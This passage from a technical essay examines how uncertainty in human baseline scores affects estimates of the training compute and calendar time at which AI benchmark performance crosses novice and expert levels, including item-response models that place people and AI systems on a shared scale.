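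Even with this help, W is poorly known. The relative error of the gap is at most about 30 percent, but the slope is only just significant (p = 0.046), so the upper Fieller limit for W would be too high to be useful. The published interval for the superforecaster crossing may itself be too narrow. If the bootstrap held the human score fixed, it left out an error of ±0.02 points, which is a factor of 5 in compute each way at the fitted slope.

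Both human scores also come from median forecasts, which Karger and colleagues took from about 49 people per question for the public and 8 for the superforecasters. A group's median forecast usually beats a typical member's, and the public's score probably gained more from using the median because its group was larger. The distance between a typical member of the public and a typical superforecaster may therefore well be greater than 0.9 orders of magnitude.

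### How an S-curve stretches the distance

For the sigmoid used earlier, with floor c, ceiling d and steepness k, the distance is

W = (1/k) × {ln[(h_E − c)/(d − h_E)] − ln[(h_N − c)/(d − h_N)]}

The midpoint m cancels, as the intercept does for a line, but the floor and ceiling remain. The table compares a line of slope 12 with the earlier invented curve, which has a floor of 25 percent, a ceiling of 95 percent and a steepest slope of 12 points.

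| Novice and expert scores (percent) | W on the line | W on the S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 45 and 75 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 35 and 65 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 30 and 60 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 60 and 90 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 30 and 90 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

*Illustration with invented inputs: distance in orders of magnitude of compute.*

The first four rows all have a 30-point gap, but W differs among them by an order of magnitude, depending on how close the scores are to the floor or ceiling. (A line fitted to models over the whole range would be less steep than 12, which would make up part of the difference.) In the last row, the scores at both ends lengthen the distance, and the line understates the compute ratio by a factor of about 300.

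Error in the human scores also matters more on the S-curve. The slope is 5.9 points per order of magnitude of compute at 35 percent and 11.8 at 65 percent, so the same 3-point error adds four times as much variance at the novice end as at the expert end. If the steepness k has a relative error of 25 percent, W is 3.0 orders of magnitude with a standard error of 0.95, and the human scores account for 36 percent of the variance instead of 24. Researchers tend to spend their money on testing experts, but here a more precise novice score would narrow the interval more than a more precise expert score.

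### Novices who score no better than guessing

On GPQA Diamond, the novice score is below the 25 percent expected from guessing. A list of human baselines from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab gives 21.9 percent for skilled, motivated people who had or were pursuing PhDs in other fields. There is therefore no novice crossing, and W has no finite estimate.

A straight line with the slope of 12 from the error budget and OpenAI's expert score of 69.7 percent gives a W of 4.0 orders of magnitude and puts the novice crossing near 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. But most models below 10^24 FLOP score close to chance regardless of their exact compute, so the data don't single out that figure.

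Such a score can give only a lower limit on W. If the 21.9 percent came from 198 independent answers, its 95 percent interval would extend up to 27.7 percent. The shallower S-curve from the error budget has a steepest slope of 12 and a ceiling of 97 percent. With that curve and the expert score held at 69.7 percent, W is at least 5.6 orders of magnitude, with no upper limit.

Even this lower limit assumes that the score is unbiased, but it is probably biased. Diamond admits only questions that at most one of three non-experts answered correctly, which lowered the non-experts' scores, just as the choice of questions raised the scores of the experts who checked them. Suppose three people guess on every question. Of the questions that pass this rule, half were answered correctly by one guesser and half by none, so the guessers score 17 percent on the final set, although they would score 25 percent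 on a second attempt.

By the same arithmetic, if non-experts scored 22 percent on the selected questions, new people of equal ability would score about 39 percent. This estimate is rough because it assumes exactly three independent answers per question and equally difficult questions. But on the same S-curve, W would be 2.9 orders of magnitude with a novice score of 39 percent and 4.6 with a score of 30 percent, both below the supposed lower limit of 5.6. Testing new non-experts on the final set would remove the bias. If they also scored at the guessing floor, an analyst could measure the distance from a stated score above it, such as 35 percent, or choose a test where novices clearly beat guessing.

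### Is the human range narrow or wide?

According to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, chess programs took roughly forty years to go from a weak amateur rating of 1300 to the world champion's 2800. Draughts (checkers) programs also took around forty years, and Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. AI Impacts uses these cases to challenge some writers' argument that human abilities occupy a narrow band, so that AI will pass quickly from the level of a "village idiot" to that of Einstein. It traces a version of this argument to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. AI Impacts cautions that board games may be unusual. It also doubts that the similarity of human brains proves the band is narrow, because harmful mutations would produce large differences in ability even if brains are hard to improve on.

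These durations can't be converted into compute at today's growth rate, because computing budgets grew at different rates in those decades and programs also improved for reasons other than compute. A few writers have tried to estimate the compute directly. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that AI ability rises by about 1.2 human standard deviations (SDs) per order of magnitude of effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra compute. Its main evidence is a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams with known human percentiles. GPT-4, with 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute, scored higher by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 on AP calculus.

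Redwood Research says its figure has "huge error bars" but doesn't calculate them or carry any error in the human scores through to the result. Sampling error in the percentiles is probably small, because so many people take these exams. The choice of exam matters far more. The SAT gain over 1.5 orders of magnitude of training compute implies that one human standard deviation takes 3 orders of magnitude, while the calculus gain over 1 order of magnitude implies about half an order.

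The forum post *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?* (tickybob, 2025) bases its estimate on differences between human brains. The number of neurons in the cortex varies among people with an SD of up to 17 percent, and brain volume explains perhaps 5 percent of the variance in intelligence test results. If neurons explained all of the variance, their SD would have to be 1/√0.05 = 4.5 times as large, or 76 percent. The most able of 10 billion people, 6.5 SDs above the median, would then have 5.9 times the median number of neurons. A language model with 6 times the parameters requires about 36 times the compute, so the distance from the median person to the most able is about 1.5 orders of magnitude.

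This toy model has no error bars and uses no benchmark scores. With its other published inputs, an SD of 10 percent and 15 percent of variance explained, the distance to the genius falls to 0.9 orders of magnitude. Changing the model's form has a larger effect than changing its inputs. A commenter suggested that the factors behind intelligence might multiply instead of adding up. If each SD multiplied the neuron count by 1.76, the distance would be 3.2 orders of magnitude. The additive version also can't describe novices, because it gives a negative neuron count to anyone more than 1.3 SDs below the median.

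| Basis of the estimate | SDs per order of magnitude | Orders from the median to the best in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, overall figure | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Redwood Research, from the Go program AlphaGo Zero | 2 to 4 | 0.8 to 1.5 |
| Redwood Research, from brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| tickybob, additive | not constant | 1.0 |
| tickybob, multiplicative | 2.0 | 1.5 |

*Last column calculated from the published figures, with ability assumed to follow a normal distribution. Redwood Research's figures refer to effective compute.*

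Estimates of the distance range from half an order of magnitude to 2.6 orders of magnitude, even without error bars. In Go, the answer depends heavily on what one measures. Programs took decades to cross the human range, but according to Redwood Research, one training run of AlphaGo Zero went from about the 1,000th-best human level to beyond the best with less than a threefold increase in compute. Benchmark curves can't settle the dispute yet either, because an interval like the illustration's, from 1.5 to 5.1 orders of magnitude, is compatible with both a narrow human range and a wide one.

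### From compute to calendar time

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, compute grows by an order of magnitude in 1/log10(5) = 1.4 years. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the growth rate, fourfold to sixfold, gives 1.3 to 1.7 years.

A 3-point error in a human score equals about four months of compute growth if AI scores rise 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, and 1.4 years if they rise 3 points. In the illustration, the compute distance from novice to expert (W) is 2.5 orders of magnitude, or 3.6 years of growth, with a 95 percent interval from 2.1 to 7.3 years. Uncertainty in the growth rate adds little to the width of this interval, because its relative error is only about 8 percent, compared with 29 percent for W.

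These figures describe how long developers would need to scale up if algorithms did not improve. Redwood Research estimates that effective compute, which includes algorithmic improvements, grows around 15-fold a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. At that rate, developers would cover the same 2.5 orders in 2.1 years. This faster rate is appropriate for a slope estimated from models built around the same time. If the slope already includes the benefit of newer methods, using the faster rate counts that benefit twice.

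ForecastBench results give a rough check on the benchmark's W of 0.9 orders of magnitude, which would take 1.3 years of compute growth alone. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, a later analysis by the benchmark's developers at the Forecasting Research Institute, found that AI scores were improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year. At that rate, closing the 0.025-point gap between the public and superforecasters would take 1.6 years. In 2024 the best model had roughly matched the public, with help from crowd forecasts on some questions. By 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put the best systems level with superforecasters, so the real interval was about two years. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and plans a new round for autumn 2026. If the original superforecaster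 score were off by one standard error, about 0.01 points, the date of parity would move by roughly eight months at 0.016 points a year.

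## Statistical models that fit people and AI systems together

For all the estimates so far, analysts drew the human score as a line across the plot and added its error separately. They can instead treat each group of people in the data as another test-taker, alongside the AI systems, and estimate the ability of each in a single model. The estimate of the training compute at which AI reaches human scores then includes the error in those scores without it being added separately, provided the analyst carries that error through to the last step.

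### One scale for every test-taker

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model one score based on many benchmarks. It uses the framework of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which assumes

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the test-taker's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores rise with ability. The original fit covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with 1,324 scores. Nothing in the equation requires the test-taker to be a machine. If a group of experts scores p on one benchmark, its ability is

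C = D + (1/α) × ln[p / (1 − p)]

and if the group took several benchmarks, the fit finds the ability that best explains all its scores.

Pooling helps most when one of the benchmarks is steep. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML with a slope (α) of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. Near 50 percent, a score rises by α/4 for each index point, which is 2 accuracy points on WeirdML and 5.25 on ARC-AGI. A 5-point error in a human score therefore becomes an error of 2.5 index points on WeirdML and 0.95 on ARC-AGI. If a group took both tests, with independent errors of this size, the best combined estimate would have an error of 0.9 index points. That is less than a month of progress for the leading models, which have gained 14 index points a year since reasoning models appeared, according to *Alexander Barry*, Epoch AI's staff page for the statistician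 who leads work on the index.

A joint fit also accounts for errors that people and AI systems share. If a benchmark is harder than the fit estimates, the fit underestimates the ability of everyone who took it, and much of that error cancels when people and AI systems are compared. A Bayesian fit preserves these shared errors by producing many draws, each a complete set of plausible abilities and difficulties. The analyst finds the training compute at which AI reaches the human score in each draw, and the spread of the results includes the uncertainty in the human scores. Separate error bars can't replace the draws, partly because they depend on how the scale is fixed. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two models have no error bars, and every other interval describes a position relative to them.

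### The first analysis, on a single scale

In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added groups of people to the Rosetta Stone data as if they were AI models. It then extended a straight line through the abilities of the top three models at each date.

| Group | Estimated ability | When the AI trend crosses it |
|---|---|---|
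| Average Human | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled Generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain Expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of Domain Experts | 2.97 | not stated |
| Top Performer | 4.53 | October 2027 |

*Results for technical and scientific benchmarks. Skilled generalists have advanced education in another field.*

The lab gives a 95 percent interval of May 2027 to March 2028 for the last crossing, but states that the interval does not account for uncertainty in the top performers' level. Although the model was fitted to people and AI systems together, the forecast treated the top performers' ability as fixed.

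The omission could easily matter as much as everything the interval includes. The dates in the table imply that the AI trend rises by about 0.82 units a year, so an error of 0.34 units in the top performers' ability would move the crossing by five months. That is the distance from the central date to either end of the interval. The lab lists only two scores for this group, both 90 percent. One is the top player's score on GeoBench, a benchmark that includes images, and the other is the score of a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist on MATH Level 5. If, for illustration, α were 2 on both tests and the true scores were 95 percent, the group's ability would be 0.37 units higher and the crossing 5.5 months later.

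The lab did calculate error bars for the groups. Following a rule from the Rosetta Stone paper, it shifted each group's estimated ability until the model's loss, its total misfit to the data, rose by 5 percent. The lab calls the result a 95 percent interval, but how often such intervals contain the true ability varies with the data and the model. Under the likelihood cutoff of 1.92 described earlier, a 95 percent interval would correspond to a rise in loss of only about 0.3 percent, assuming 1,324 independent scores with normal errors.

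A single scale also can't describe people and AI systems on every kind of test. When the lab included all the benchmarks, average people came out as more capable than domain experts. Most of the average people's scores came from common-sense tests that people find easy and AI systems used to find hard, while the experts had mainly taken hard science tests. The lab therefore dropped eight of the 38 benchmarks from its main analysis. In a separate experiment, it kept those eight but filled in scores of 100 percent for generalists and experts wherever average people had scored above 90 percent. Most of the expert groups then moved back above average people, which suggests that missing data caused much of the problem.

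### The second analysis, with four skills

The lab's second analysis, written in late August 2026, replaced the single ability with four. Each benchmark gives each skill a weight, and the expected score is

floor + (1 − floor) / (1 + e^(−(weighted sum of skills − difficulty)))

so strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. The lab named the skills after the benchmarks that depend on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks that a system works through on its own) and legacy question answering. Nine human groups are in the fit, including committees and two groups of high-school students. Every ability has a full posterior distribution.

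Only 6 percent of the table of test-takers and benchmarks is filled, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of skills. The lab therefore required some human groups to be at least as good as others on every skill. For example, domain experts can't be rated below skilled generalists, or a committee below its members. It also assumed, less strictly, that each new release in a family of AI models tends to improve on the last. With both assumptions, all ten runs agreed on the four skills. The final model predicts left-out scores much better than a single scale does, but adding the human ordering alone made practically no difference to prediction, so the data provide little evidence for or against that ordering.

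The ordering matters most where nobody tested the group in question.

| Human group | Scores in the fit | Of these, on the three tests that define fluid intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Average Human | 12 | 3 |
| Committee of Average Humans | 5 | 2 |
| Skilled Generalist | 11 | 1 |
| Committee of Skilled Generalists | 1 | 0 |
| Domain Expert | 13 | 0 |
| Committee of Domain Experts | 3 | 0 |
| Top Performer | 2 | 0 |
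| High School Qualifier | 1 | 0 |
| High School Top Performer | 4 | 0 |

*Counted from the lab's list of human baselines. The three tests are ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT, a test of visual physics.*

The lab forecasts that AI will match domain experts on fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028. But neither group has a score on any of the three tests, so their positions depend on the ordering and on tests that only partly draw on this skill. The lab also forecasts that the best AI systems will match skilled generalists on agentic skill in summer 2026 and pass committees of domain experts by mid-2027. These forecasts have a similar weakness, because the list has no human score for any of the three benchmarks that define agentic skill. The lab estimates an 85 to 95 percent probability that AI has already passed each human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning.

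The lab estimated the dates by tracking the highest ability among AI models in each posterior draw and extending it at the rate it had risen over a year and a half. This time, human abilities also varied between draws. The lab mainly reports 50 and 80 percent intervals, and notes that the 95 percent intervals extend several years further, and much further for agentic capabilities. It thinks better human baselines would do the most to narrow the date ranges, especially for agentic capabilities, where human abilities are estimated from a handful of measurements.

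### When runs settle on different answers

Four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six, although all ten found the same four skills and fit the scores equally well. On average, the four runs put people 2.7 units lower on agentic capabilities and 0.7 units higher on fluid intelligence, on the model's internal scale. They imply that AI will soon have passed every human group on agentic capabilities but is still below average people on fluid intelligence. In the other six runs, AI has probably passed average people on fluid intelligence. Forecast dates from the two sets of runs differ by a few months to several years.

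The lab's main dates come from the six runs that agree, so their intervals leave out the uncertainty about which solution is right. In an invented example, one solution puts a crossing in mid-2027 and the other 18 months later, each with a standard deviation of 6 months. Weighting them equally raises the standard deviation to 10.8 months. The weights shouldn't be taken from the share of runs that reach each solution. A run tends to stay near the solution it finds first, so a solution reached by six runs out of ten doesn't necessarily have a 60 percent probability of being right. Unless the analyst can estimate the weights properly, it is safer to report both sets of dates. Collecting more AI scores of the same kind may not show which solution is right, since the two differ mainly in where they place people. Testing experts on agentic tasks would address that difference directly.

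### Noise, overlap and bias in the human scores

The lab checked its second model by finding where each observed score fell within the range the model predicted. If the model were well calibrated, the scores would be spread evenly across their predicted ranges, but they bunched near the center. The lab concludes that its predictive intervals are wider than necessary. The check doesn't show that the crossing intervals are also too wide, because it covers only scores on existing benchmarks. A crossing also depends on extending a trend into the future and on estimates of people's positions that few scores constrain.

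The human error in the fit also differs from the sampling error discussed earlier, because each benchmark has its own noise level that doesn't depend on how many people took the test. The fit therefore treats a VPCT score from three volunteers as no noisier than one from a thousand. An analyst could improve the fit by adding each human study's sampling variance to the noise of its score.

Both analyses use benchmark averages instead of answers to individual questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that splitting a benchmark in two would double its weight without adding any data. The domain experts' scores have a similar problem, because five of the 13 come from GPQA, its Diamond subset, or the biology and chemistry parts of either. If these scores include the same experts' lucky answers to the same questions, the fit counts that luck more than once. One of the five is the 81 percent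 score on Diamond, which has the selection bias described earlier. A joint fit can't reveal this bias unless other scores conflict with it.

How human performers are categorized still matters. The lab counted the Olympiad medalist's 90 percent score as a top performer's in the first analysis and as a domain expert's in the second.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, point out that models of this type need dense, representative data, which are often unavailable. They propose instead to define a question's level as −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly. If B is 10, 1 person in 100 would correctly answer a question at level 2. Since no study has tested a sample of the whole world, they use a language model to extrapolate from groups that researchers have tested, such as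 students in international school surveys. In checks on groups with known results, the best versions had low errors. The method avoids assuming an ordering of human groups, but its human reference depends on the language model's estimates for people nobody tested.

### From ability to compute

Both of the lab's analyses give dates, and a date interval doesn't translate directly into a compute interval. At the fivefold yearly growth in training compute mentioned earlier, the largest training runs would grow by a factor of four, or 0.6 orders of magnitude, in the ten months from May 2027 to March 2028. This factor doesn't measure the uncertainty in the compute needed to match top performers, because AI abilities also rise through better methods.

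A compute version needs a second equation that relates ability to log10 compute, x:

C = κ × x + b

Here κ is the ability gained per order of magnitude of compute, and b reflects the quality of training methods at a stated date. If H is the human group's ability, the crossing is x* = (H − b)/κ. This has the same form as the crossing on a straight benchmark line. Counting x from the models' average compute and treating errors in κ as independent of the others,

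Var(x*) ≈ [Var(H − b) + x*² × Var(κ)] / κ²

The formula thus adds the error in the compute relation to the error in the human group's ability. Its first term uses the variance of H − b because H and b come from the same fit and share some errors. With posterior draws, the analyst can skip the formula and solve for x* in each draw.

The relation between ability and compute is poorly known. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates it within three families of Meta's models. Converted to base-10 logarithms, its results are 0.41 units per order of magnitude for LLaMA, 0.46 for LLaMA 2 and 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1. In the lab's first analysis, domain experts are 1 unit above skilled generalists. If its units matched those of the original paper, that distance would be between 2.2 and 3.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of 150 to 4,200 in compute. (The lab changed the set of benchmarks and the zero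 point, so the units match only roughly.)

An error budget can use the average of the three slopes, 0.39, with a relative error of 25 percent, which is about the spread among the families. It also needs two inputs that are invented here, a standard error of 0.2 units for H − b and a crossing 2 orders of magnitude above average compute. The error in H − b then contributes 0.52 orders of magnitude and the error in the slope contributes 0.50, which combine to 0.72. With these inputs, better human testing could remove at most about half of the variance.

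The relation between ability and log compute may not be a straight line either. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that, within sets of models trained on the same data mixture, ability rises linearly with log compute on all ten benchmarks it examined. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares models across developers, relating log compute to MMLU-Pro scores after a transformation that straightens an S-curve. Among major developers, the slope is 1.10 (standard error 0.24) for models below the median compute and 0.47 (0.12) for those above it. Extending the steeper slope to a high human score would put the crossing less than half as many orders of magnitude of compute away as extending the shallower one.

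The choice of ability scale adds to this problem. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine the spacing of index points, much as they do for IQ. Stretching part of the scale wouldn't change how models and people rank, but it could turn a straight trend into a curved one and so move any point beyond the data where the AI trend crosses human scores.

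*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) provides a template for fitting people and AI systems together. In its statistical model, each ability depends on the logarithm of the AI model's size plus an error specific to that AI model and ability. An adapted version could replace size with training compute, add release date and model family, and allow for errors in the compute estimates. Human groups would have abilities but no compute values.

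Such a fit could also use AI models with undisclosed compute. OpenAI's o1-preview, which had to be left out of the GPQA Diamond budget, would help to estimate how hard each benchmark is and therefore how skilled the experts are, but it would add almost nothing to the estimate of κ. A fit with four skills would also require estimating four values of κ, each with its own crossing for the same group of people.
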